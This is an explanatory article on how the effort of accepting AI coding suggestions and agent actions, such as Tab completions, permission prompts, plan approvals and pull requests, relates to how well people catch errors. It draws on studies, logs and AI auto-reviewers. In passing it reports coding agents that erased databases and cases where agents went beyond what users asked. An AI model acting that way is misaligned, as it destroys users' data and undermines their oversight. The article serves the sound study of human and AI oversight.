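# How the effort of accepting an AI suggestion affects the quality of human review

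## What does accepting an AI suggestion involve, and how is review quality measured?

Many AI tools propose code, text or actions for a person to accept or reject. A programmer may press one key to take a suggested line, click a button to let an AI system run a command, or merge a large set of finished changes after an hour of reading. *Acceptance effort* is the work an interface requires before an AI suggestion takes effect, from one keystroke to a written justification. Researchers and designers want to know whether acceptance effort affects how many errors people catch. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where all these ways of accepting are in use, and few studies vary acceptance effort while holding everything else constant.

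A small mistake makes the interfaces easier to compare. In December 2026 a company wants to delete the records of customers who have not logged in for two years, and an AI tool writes this database command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login > '2024-12-01';`

The command should use `<` instead of `>`. As written, it deletes everyone who has logged in since December 2024 and keeps the dormant accounts. Losses on this scale have been caused by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps to finish a task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions database erasures by an agent from the company Replit among these systems' irreversible errors.

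### The same mistake in six interfaces

The details below are for Microsoft, GitHub and Anthropic tools as of late 2026. Other products have different buttons and defaults.

| Interface | What the person sees | What accepts it | Cost of rejecting | Undo | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | The line in grey at the cursor | Tab | Almost none: keep typing | Easy until someone runs the code | Nobody, unless the team reviews code later |
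| Diff in the editor | Lines added and removed | "Keep", for one change, one file or everything | A click on "Undo", then a fix or a new request | Easy until someone runs the code | Nobody, unless the team reviews code later |
| Code from a chat | A block of code in the conversation | Copy, insert or apply | None: leave it there | Easy until someone runs the code | Nobody, unless the team reviews code later |
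| Permission prompt | One command, about to run | "Yes" | The task stalls or the agent tries another way | Only from a database backup | Nobody: the command has run |
| Plan approval | Proposed steps, mostly in prose | One choice from a short menu | Explaining what to change, then reading a new plan | Depends on what the agent has done since | The person or a second AI model, depending on the choice |
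| Agent's pull request | A description and a diff of every file | A merge button, sometimes after approvals | Written comments, a wait, another reading | A second pull request for the code, a backup for the records | Mostly before the merge: colleagues and automated tests, where the project requires them |

An *inline completion* is suggested code shown in grey at the cursor. In Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, Tab accepts the whole suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and another shortcut accepts only the next word, according to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. The programmer can still edit the code after accepting it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a company's logs, which record acceptances and later edits separately. This separation matters for counting errors because a programmer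 who presses Tab and then corrects a wrong sign has caught the mistake, but a count of Tab presses would show only an acceptance.

A *diff* is a display of the lines a change adds and removes. When an agent edits files through GitHub's assistant Copilot, Visual Studio Code highlights each change and offers the buttons Keep and Undo. The editor has already saved the change to disk by then, so running the program runs the new code. Keep only clears the change from the list of edits awaiting review. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that this list omits changes an agent made through terminal commands or scripts. One older version of the feature, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, can keep edits automatically after a countdown. The acceptance effort is then zero, and the person has to act to refuse an edit.

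To use code from a chat window, the programmer has to decide where it belongs and move it there, which takes a click or two. As with an inline completion or a diff, accepting the code usually puts text into a file, and it can't damage customers' records until somebody runs it. The exception is a command that the programmer pastes into a terminal and runs immediately.

A *permission prompt* is a request for a person to allow or deny one action before an agent takes it. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If the person approves the deletion, the active customers are deleted from the database. Claude Code can undo edits made with its own file tools, but Anthropic's documentation says this doesn't cover files changed by shell commands. Microsoft likewise directs users of its editor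 to the database's own recovery tools.

Many users now see few approval prompts. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user, and interactive sessions in recent versions generally start in that mode. Even in Manual mode, the prompt for a command can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to automatic review, so a single choice may also determine how later actions are reviewed.

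*Plan approval* is a request that a person accept an agent's proposed steps before it starts work. The plan for the company's task might read "delete customers inactive for two years", which is what the company wants. The agent has not yet written the wrong sign, so even a careful review of the plan could not reveal it. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code lists the choices at this point: approve and continue with automatic review, approve and check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Pressing Shift+Tab at this prompt approves the plan, although elsewhere in the program it only switches between modes.

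A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes that someone must merge before it joins a shared codebase. The faulty line may now be in one of thirty changed files, but this interface also gives the most opportunity for a second reviewer to check the work. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, and the project's automated workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until someone clicks to allow them, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. But required reviews and required tests are both optional, and administrators can bypass them by default, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. A project can also require a pull request without requiring anyone to review it, an option introduced in GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021). Administrators can even let an AI review count as one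 of the required approvals, through a setting that is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

Undoing a merge takes a second pull request, which someone also has to merge, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*. This restores the old code, but if the program has already run and changed or deleted customer records, the company still needs a backup to recover them.

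### Acceptance effort and inspection effort

*Inspection effort* is the work it takes to judge whether a suggestion is right, regardless of what the interface requires. It is easy to confuse with acceptance effort because the two often rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. Merging the thirty-file pull request takes one click, but judging it could take an hour, because the reviewer has to find the deletion, work out what `last_login` stores and which way the dates compare, and then do the same for everything else in the change. A dialog that makes the person wait ten seconds and type the word "customers" before the deletion can run requires much more acceptance effort than pressing Tab, but the person can complete it without checking the date comparison.

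Some of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed explained why an agent's work is hard to inspect. They understood the code only superficially because they had not written it, and there was a lot of it. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to reread the whole change, since the agent might have altered other parts. The interviews describe how people work with agents and do not compare interfaces, but they suggest why clicking the accept button is rarely where most of the effort of a careful review goes.

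A designer can directly set how much effort it takes to accept a suggestion, but it is harder to make people inspect it, because they can complete the required steps without reading. An extra step might lead someone to look at the line that is wrong. It might also just make accepting more tiresome, so that they reject more suggestions of every kind, including good ones. Both effects would increase the number of errors caught, but only the first would improve judgment, and distinguishing them requires at least two measures.

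### Four measures

The *acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions or requests shown that people accept. The *catch rate* is the share of bad suggestions or actions that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that are bad.

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to find because tools can log it with no extra work. What counts as an acceptance depends on the interface. For code in a chat, GitHub counts clicking the Copy button but not pressing Ctrl+C. Agents' edits go straight into files, and in GitHub's sample data an agent adds 2,342 lines with zero recorded acceptances. GitHub reads a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions as a sign that they are relevant and useful, but careless review could also produce a high rate.

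A hypothetical example shows how much the acceptance rate leaves out. Suppose four reviewers each see 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are bad, a prevalence of 5%.

| Reviewer | Bad items caught (of 50) | Good items rejected (of 950) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 95 | 80% | 10% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| Careless | 10 | 125 | 20% | 13% | 86.5% | 83.5% |
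| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5% |

Acceptance rate is a poor guide to review quality, because the careful and the careless reviewer have the same rate even though the careful one lets 10 bad items through and the careless one 40. Overall accuracy is no better, because the reviewer who accepts everything scores highest. Catch rate alone would rank the reviewer who rejects everything first, so it means little without the false rejection rate.

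Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling signals from noise, turns this pair of rates into two other quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell bad items from good ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting. Writing $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false rejection rate, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

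$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the criterion. A reviewer with a lower $c$ rejects more readily. The careful reviewer has a $d'$ of about 2.1 and the careless one about 0.3.

If the careful reviewer becomes more suspicious but no better at reading code, $d'$ stays at 2.1, and a false rejection rate of 30% goes with a catch rate of about 95%. The reviewer catches roughly 7 more bad items than before and rejects 190 more good ones. A study that reported only the rise in catch rate from 80% to 95% would make the new interface look like a clear success. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual measures in research on AI-assisted decisions, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show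 whether a design has moved people's threshold.

Where the threshold ought to sit depends on prevalence and on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states the rule as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be if the item is bad than if it is good before rejecting pays off. With $p$ for prevalence:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

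The numerator of the second fraction is the value of accepting a good item plus the loss from rejecting one. The denominator is the value of catching a bad item plus the loss from missing one. If the two sums are equal and 5% of items are bad, the ratio is 19, so a sensible reviewer accepts items despite mild doubts. If the denominator is 19 times the numerator, which seems modest for a company's customer records, the ratio falls to 1, and the reviewer should reject an item whenever what they see is more likely in a bad item than in a good one. Accepting nearly everything can therefore be reasonable where errors are rare and do little harm.

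### Planted errors

In ordinary use, nobody can fill in the table above. A log records that someone accepted the deletion command, but not whether the command was wrong. Some bad items are discovered weeks later, and others never are. People also seldom find out whether the items they rejected would have worked. Without knowing which items were bad, a researcher can't calculate the catch rate or the false rejection rate.

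A *planted error* is a mistake or harmful action that researchers insert to see whether reviewers catch it. For the deletion, a researcher would prepare one version with `<` and one with `>`, show each to different people among other suggestions, and count how many people reject or correct each one. The correct version is needed to measure the false rejection rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method in an experiment whose reviewers were AI models. Each of the 19 tasks came with one sound recommendation and one that broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the breach was always on the screen, so missing information could not explain a missed error. The researchers also recorded whether a rejection named the requirement that was actually broken, because a reviewer can reject a faulty suggestion without finding the error, for example by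 refusing the deletion command because the table name looks odd.

Few people will review hundreds of items, so the counts are often small. A reviewer who catches all four planted errors has a catch rate of 100%, and the formula for $d'$ has no finite value at that rate. The usual correction adds one half to the number caught and one to the number planted, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

To isolate the effect of acceptance effort, a researcher has to show two groups of reviewers the same items with the same information and change only what they must do to accept. Planting the same error in two different interfaces is not enough. If one group sees a planted deletion in a permission prompt and the other sees it in a thirty-file pull request, the groups differ in acceptance effort, but also in inspection effort, the chance of undoing the change and the number of other people who might notice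 it. Any of these could cause a difference in catch rate.

The share of planted errors in an experiment can also affect the results. The first fraction in the threshold rule is 1 if half the items are bad, but 19 if only 5% are. Participants who notice the high error rate have good reason to reject more readily than they would at work, so the experiment may overstate how many errors they would catch there.

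## What do acceptance rates say about how carefully people review?

In early 2022 GitHub wanted to know which of its Copilot usage measurements best matched programmers' own view of whether the tool helped them. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage logs. These users accepted 27% of the inline completions they saw. The survey asked how much they agreed with twelve statements, such as that Copilot made them more productive, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into one score.

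Of all the logged measures, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with that score, at 0.24. This surprised the researchers, who had also recorded whether accepted code survived. On average, 64% of a user's accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes, but these shares had almost no correlation with the score (0.06 and 0.00). Part of the gap comes from the denominator. Dividing the surviving completions by all those shown, instead of by those accepted, raises the correlations to 0.21 and 0.17, because the result then also depends on the acceptance rate.

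The score measures how productive people felt, and a correlation of 0.24 leaves about 94% of its variation unexplained. GitHub did not check whether the accepted code was correct, so the study cannot show how often programmers caught errors. Ziegler and colleagues explain their result by proposing that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template to edit. If they are right, programmers sometimes accept code they already know is wrong, so pressing Tab does not necessarily mean they judged it correct.

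Later log studies of other tools report a wide range of rates. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of JetBrains' programming editors accept 31% of the completions they see. The company then gave some users a filter that hides completions they seem likely to reject. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language. People were still pressing Tab to accept grey text, so the higher rate doesn't show that they had become less careful.

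In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) report that the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after they added a similar filter to an assistant with nine active users. The filter cut requests for suggestions by about 35%. Even if all of those requests would have ended in rejection, removing them would have raised the rate only to about 28%, so something else probably changed between the two periods, such as the tasks people were working on.

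Acceptance also varies between developers and over time. In the company logs that Jiang and colleagues studied, the reported accuracy scores imply that developers accepted about 10% of the most recent suggestions. The best predictors of acceptance were the editor version, a proxy for the AI model version, and the developer's own acceptance rate over the previous week. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code did not distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. A developer with a high acceptance rate might be careless, or might do work that the tool handles well.

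In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues asked 21 programmers to go back over their sessions and label what they had been doing at each point. A model that predicted acceptance from the code and the suggestion was right 62% of the time, and 84% of the time when it also used the programmers' labels. Ordinary logs lack these labels, so they leave out much of what determines whether someone accepts a suggestion.

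### Permission prompts and plans

Acceptance rates for coding agents' permission prompts are far higher. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%, and added that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Both articles argue for letting an AI reviewer take over most of these decisions, and neither says how many users or prompts its figures are based on.

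The 93% and 97% rates count individual requests equally, so permission to run a project's tests counts as much as permission to delete a database. Approvals and rejections add up to 100% in the August figures, so the count apparently excludes prompts that nobody answered.

Refusals fell from 7% to 3% in about five months, but these two figures alone don't show whether people became less careful. Anthropic also released new models in that time, which may have proposed fewer bad actions. The group of people who still saw prompts changed too, because some users had switched to automatic review and others had written standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt.

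The 39% covers cases where Claude presented a plan and the user declined it. According to Anthropic's guide, a user can also open the plan in a text editor, correct it and then approve it, so a corrected plan may count as an approval.

### Why the rates are not comparable

| Source | What is counted | What counts as not accepting | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Completions shown in Copilot | Anything except accepting | 27% |
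| de Moor and colleagues | Completions shown in JetBrains editors | Ignoring or dismissing the completion | 31% |
| Al Awad and colleagues | Suggestions in a research centre's assistant | Asking for another suggestion, or 30 seconds of inactivity | 18.4%, then 34.2% |
| Anthropic | Permission prompts in Claude Code | Refusing the action | 97% |
| Anthropic | Plans in Claude Code | Declining the plan | 61% |

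When a programmer keeps typing, the log records the completion as rejected, whether or not they read it, whereas a permission prompt stops the agent until somebody answers. Suppose a programmer accepts 31 of 100 completions and never looks at 60 of the other 69. The acceptance rate is 31%, but it is about 78% among the 40 completions the programmer considered.

Acceptance rates also depend on which suggestions a tool filters out before showing them. JetBrains' editors showed only 31% of the completions that the AI model generated. Users accepted 31% of those shown, or about 10% of all those generated. The rate for the same feature can also vary between editors. *Smart Paste* (2025) describes a Google tool that suggests edits to code a programmer has just pasted. Developers accepted 45% of its suggestions in the company's code editor, 49% in an editor for database queries and 35% in Colab,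 where people write code in notebooks.

The size of a suggestion also affects the acceptance rate. Ziegler and colleagues warn that cutting each suggestion in half would probably turn one acceptance into two without adding many rejections. With 27 acceptances and 73 rejections, doubling the acceptances would raise the rate from 27% to about 43%, although the programmer would end up with the same code. Mozannar and colleagues found that using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestions to display could favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

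The biggest difference is probably in what people are judging. An inline completion is a guess at what the programmer is about to write, and it can be good code that the programmer doesn't want. A permission prompt usually concerns a step in a task that the user has already requested. Anthropic says that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough indication of how rare dangerous actions are. It used an AI model to classify about a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These were not Claude Code's permission prompts, and an irreversible action can be what the user wants, so 0.8% is not an estimate of how many prompts deserve a refusal, but it makes it plausible that only a small percentage do.

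### What a 97% approval rate allows

The approval rate follows from the prevalence $b$, the catch rate $c$ and the false rejection rate $f$. People approve the bad prompts that they fail to catch and the good ones that they don't wrongly reject:

$$\text{Approval rate} = b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)$$

Very different values on the right can produce the same total. Here are three hypothetical groups of users who each answer 10,000 prompts.

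| Users | Bad prompts | Bad prompts refused | Good prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Poor reviewers | 100 | 14 | 287 | 97% |
| People who refuse 3% at random | 100 | 3 | 297 | 97% |

For the perfect reviewers, $b$ is 3%, $c$ is 100% and $f$ is zero. For the poor reviewers, $b$ is 1% and $c$ is 13.6%, the catch rate in an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. Their false rejection rate of about 2.9% is not a measurement. It is the value that brings the total to 97%:

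$$0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.971 \approx 0.970$$

The formula does limit what the catch rate and false rejection rate can be. Refusals make up 3% of all answers, so refused bad prompts can't exceed 3% of all prompts. If 10% of prompts were bad, the catch rate could be at most 30%. If fewer than 3% were bad, it could be anything from zero to 100%. The false rejection rate has a much narrower range, with a maximum of about 3% if 1% of prompts were bad. When bad prompts are rare, we can infer from a 97% approval rate that users seldom refuse good actions, but we can infer almost nothing about what share of bad ones they stop.

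### Does 97% show reflexive clicking?

Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests "many users are clicking through reflexively". The rate supports that conclusion only if careful users would approve noticeably less often, which they would do only if appreciably more than 3% of prompts were bad. Anthropic doesn't estimate what share of prompts are bad, and its remark that most are probably safe weakens the inference.

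AI reviewers provide a useful check because they process every request that reaches them and don't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, about 99%. In a separate test with artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it refused 90.3%. OpenAI measured the approval rate on requests that users had already approved, which probably included few bad ones, and this weakens the comparison. Still, a reviewer can approve nearly all ordinary requests and be good at stopping harmful ones.

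The formula also applies to the AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. In tests that Anthropic published in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If 1% of prompts were bad, a reviewer with those two rates would approve about 98.8% of all prompts. It would approve more than the poor reviewers in the table do, while catching six times as many bad actions.

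Anthropic may well be right about its users, but the evidence for that comes from the experiment with paid testers, in which the researchers knew which command was dangerous. The 97% acceptance rate doesn't show how carefully users review, because it would be much the same if they were reading every prompt.

An approval rate also misses any supervision that happens outside the approval prompt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that people new to Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. The experienced users may be watching the work instead of approving each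 step, although the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

### Does a 39% rejection rate show careful reading?

Anthropic also takes the plan figure as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than permission prompts. It's reasonable to think many do, because declining a plan means telling Claude what to change, which is hard to do without reading at least some of it. Accepting also takes about the same effort in both cases, one choice from a short menu, so effort is unlikely to explain why users decline plans thirteen times as often. However, the comparison is between two kinds of request in ordinary use, and they differ in almost everything except the effort of accepting.

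A person may have good reasons to decline a plan even when it contains no error to catch. Someone who asks for dormant customer records to be deleted might see the plan and realise that they would rather archive them. Others may decline so they can ask a question or add a requirement they forgot to mention.

Repeated drafts raise the number of rejections further. If every task ends with an approved plan, a 39% rejection rate means about 64 rejected drafts for every 100 approved ones. A user who asks for two revisions and then approves has rejected 67% of the plans they saw, even though they and Claude may just have been working out the details.

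The formula narrows the possibilities even less here than it does for permission prompts. A 39% rejection rate would result if 39% of plans were bad and users rejected exactly those. It would also result if 10% were bad and users rejected 39% of plans regardless of whether they had errors. The rejection rate also can't show how closely users read the 61% of plans they approved.

### What other data would help

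Very short decision times can rule out careful reading. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) logged how long developers took over each suggestion and counted any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, a threshold based on pilot studies. The same reasoning applies to approvals, since nobody can read a long command in 0.3 seconds. Slow answers are harder to interpret because the person may have been looking at something else. Mozannar and colleagues used the code and the suggestion to predict how long programmers spent on each suggestion, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation.

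Later edits show some of the mistakes that people correct after accepting a suggestion. But an edit can also adapt a sound suggestion to a new purpose, and people leave errors they don't notice unedited, just as they do good code. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, 46% of accepted completions were untouched after ten minutes, but 76% were at least mostly unchanged, so many of the edits were small. *Smart Paste* reports that 58% of the characters its suggestions added were still in the file after 30 minutes, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. This difference doesn't show that people reviewed the pasted code more carefully.

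Reversals are more informative than acceptance rates. If a user approves a deletion and restores the records from a backup an hour later, the approval was probably a mistake. A refusal was probably a mistake if the user allows the same command a minute later. Anthropic used similar evidence to assemble its 52 real cases of overstepping, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This method can't find harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the small number of cases shows how rarely a company obtains a confirmed example.

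Having experts judge a sample of the prompts would reveal more. In the table above, all of the perfect reviewers' refusals stopped something bad, but only about 5% of the poor reviewers' refusals did, so checking a few dozen refusals would distinguish the two groups. Measuring the catch rate takes much more work because the bad actions that reviewers missed are among the approvals. The poor reviewers let through 86 bad actions in 9,699 approvals, so an expert would have to check about 113 approvals, on average, to find each one.

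## How closely do people check inline suggestions accepted with one key?

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted errors in inline completions to see whether students would accept them. They built Clover, an extension for Visual Studio Code that works like Copilot but suggests only one line at a time, and programmed it to suggest a wrong line every so often. For example, a student writing a counter might see `count--`, which subtracts one, when the program needed `count++`, which adds one. The researchers call these errors attention checks.

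The study took place in a first-year programming course at Temple University. The 55 students had an hour to solve the rainfall problem, a standard exercise that usually asks for the average of a series of rainfall readings. They earned credit for taking part, whatever their score. Nobody told them that some suggestions would be wrong on purpose, which makes the test more realistic than one in which people expect errors. By contrast, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), which put bugs into larger blocks of generated code, warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes.

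Hutchison and colleagues reported Spearman's rank correlations between their measures across students. This correlation is 1 if the students rank in the same order on both measures, −1 if the order is reversed, and near zero if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab-acceptance rate and failed checks | 0.73 |
| Viewing time and failed checks | −0.26 |
| Viewing time and task score | −0.17 |
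| Failed checks and task score | −0.17 |
| Tab-acceptance rate and task score | −0.10 |
| Tab-acceptance rate and viewing time | −0.47 |
| Number of times the student ran the code and viewing time | −0.47 |

Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab failed more checks, and the researchers suggest that frequent Tab acceptance may be a sign of reduced engagement. The evidence on viewing time is much weaker. With 55 students, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 from zero to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the correlations of −0.26 and −0.17 fall short, the first only narrowly. Longer viewing also went with slightly lower task scores, although the article's discussion says the opposite.

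Viewing time and task score are both weak measures of how carefully students checked suggestions. Viewing time ran until the student's next action of any kind, so it includes time spent thinking about something else. It averaged 12.2 seconds, which is long for a single line. On the task, 22 of the 55 students passed all 26 tests, and the class average was 10.4 tests. Those 22 perfect scores alone produce that average (22 × 26 ÷ 55 = 10.4), so the other 33 students must have passed almost none. The score therefore shows little more than whether a student finished with a working program.

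### How much of the 0.73 is built in?

The Tab-acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that a student accepted with Tab and did not immediately change. The failed-check rate is the share of planted errors that a student accepted, nearly always with Tab, and left alone. The second rate is almost the same measure as the first, restricted to wrong suggestions, so a student who accepts nearly everything will fail most checks, however closely they read.

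Two hypothetical classes show how large this effect can be. In one, no student can tell a wrong line from a right one, while in the other, all students can do so equally well, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.5. Within each class, students differ only in how readily they accept suggestions.

| Ordinary suggestions the student accepts | Checks failed when $d' = 0$ | Checks failed when $d' = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
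| 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 41% |

In both classes, students who accept more always fail more checks, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the students within each class are equally discerning. In a real class, each student sees a limited number of checks, and chance would lower the correlation below 1, so a value such as 0.73 could arise even if all 55 students were equally good at spotting errors. The heavy Tab users may still have been more careless than the others, but the correlation can't establish that.

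The measures also overlap because the Tab-acceptance rate includes the checks themselves. Clover showed each student about 73 suggestions on average. If seven of them had been checks, a student who failed all seven by pressing Tab would have a Tab-acceptance rate almost ten percentage points higher than a student who passed all seven, even if they treated every other suggestion identically.

A better analysis would compare how often each student accepted ordinary suggestions with how often they accepted planted errors, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for correct and incorrect advice. This should be possible because Clover's logs record which suggestions were planted. But Hutchison and colleagues don't report what share of the planted errors the average student accepted, so we can't tell from their study how often students catch errors when they can accept a suggestion with one key.

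The study also can't show whether accepting a suggestion should take more than one key, because every student could accept with Tab and no group had to do anything harder. The closest thing to a harder method was typing out the suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab, which some students chose to do. Clover logged this 71 times, from 34 students. The researchers report that it was the only behaviour associated with fewer failed checks. The extra effort may not be the reason, since students who like to type their own code probably press Tab less, and anyone who presses Tab less will tend to fail fewer checks.

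*HiLDe* (2025) compared an ordinary assistant with a completion tool that lets programmers look through alternative versions of the suggested code and choose between them. With this tool, participants spent longer evaluating suggestions before accepting them and wrote more secure code. However, the tool gave them more information as well as more to do, so the improvement may have had little to do with acceptance effort.

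### Checking after pressing Tab

Many programmers accept a suggestion first and then read, edit or run it. De Moor and colleagues link this habit to the mental effort of switching between writing code the programmer has already planned and exploring what the tool offers.

Clover's counts fit this pattern. On average, students used Tab to accept 17.1 suggestions that they left unchanged, 17.7 that they immediately edited, and 0.6 that they deleted. Students varied widely, with a few accepting far more than the rest. About half of all Tab presses were immediately followed by a change. But a student who accepted `count--` and immediately renamed the variable would also have passed the check, with the wrong sign still in place.

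Students who spent less time looking at suggestions also ran their code more often. Hutchison and colleagues say this may be because some students accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to test the logic.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) examines deferred checking more closely, using the older version of Copilot available in August 2022. The researchers gave each of 21 programmers from one large organisation a coding task of up to about 20 minutes. As in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, the programmers then chose one of twelve activities to describe what they had been doing in each short stretch of a recording. Some activities involved Copilot, such as checking a suggestion, editing one, waiting for one or writing a prompt. Others were ordinary programming, such as writing new code, testing it or looking up documentation.

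Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Editing the last accepted suggestion took another 11.9%. One of the twelve labels was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. The programmers used this label 61 times and accepted roughly 350 suggestions, so they put off fully checking fewer than one in five.

Mozannar and colleagues describe two reasons why programmers waited until after accepting a suggestion to check it. Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, and some programmers wanted to see the colours that editors use to mark different parts of code, which appeared only after they accepted the suggestion. Others wanted to see more of the code first. In one example, Copilot offered a program line by line, and an early line called a function named `cost` that did not exist yet. Nobody could have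 judged that line until the later ones arrived. Clover's single-line suggestions would give students the same reason to wait.

When programmers put off checking a suggestion, 53% of the time they checked it immediately after accepting it. They spent an average of 15.2 seconds checking these suggestions, including 3.3 seconds before pressing Tab. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. This may be because checking first leads people to reject some flawed suggestions that they would otherwise have to repair.

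These results don't show how well the later checks worked, because the researchers did not plant errors or track mistakes the programmers missed. The programmers did not immediately check the other 47% of the suggestions they had put off, and may have checked them later or not at all.

Mozannar and colleagues recommended measuring how much accepted code survives after, for example, ten minutes. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft now does something similar for Copilot, counting the accepted characters that users have not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Those intervals can capture a quick second look, but they are too short to capture an error that someone finds when running the finished program the next day.

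More recent surveys, which cover AI coding tools in general, suggest that running the code is the most common check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which scientists described using AI for a programming task. Of these, 53% mentioned running the code, fewer mentioned reading it, and only 3% mentioned automated tests. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it.

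### When deferred checking works

Missing an error before pressing Tab matters less if a later check catches it. Suppose a programmer catches 40 of 100 wrong lines before accepting them. If running the program reveals 90% of the other 60, six errors remain. If running it can't reveal that kind of error, all 60 remain.

Clover's task was well suited to accepting suggestions first and checking them later. A counter that went down instead of up would make the average wrong, students could run the tests as often as they liked, and a wrong answer did no damage. A student who accepted `count--`, saw the tests fail and corrected the sign five minutes later would have failed the attention check but still finished with a correct program. For short pieces of code like this, accepting a suggestion and testing it soon afterwards is reasonable, and it may be quicker than studying every suggested line.

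Accepting suggestions before checking them becomes riskier as unchecked changes accumulate. Copilot's inline suggestions can now rewrite or delete code elsewhere in the file or in another file, and when the programmer accepts one edit, the next can appear immediately. Microsoft calls this "tab-tab-tab" behaviour. Each acceptance still takes one key, but a programmer who checks only at the end has to find and judge several changes in different places.

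Some errors, including some security flaws, don't affect a program's output. For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), researchers asked 30 professional developers to write three short programs and planted four security flaws in the AI suggestions without telling them. Ten developers used an inline completion tool, ten used a tool that generated whole snippets from a description, and ten had no AI tool. Each group with an AI tool had 40 chances to include a planted flaw. The inline completion group included one 13 times, and the generated snippet group 33 times.

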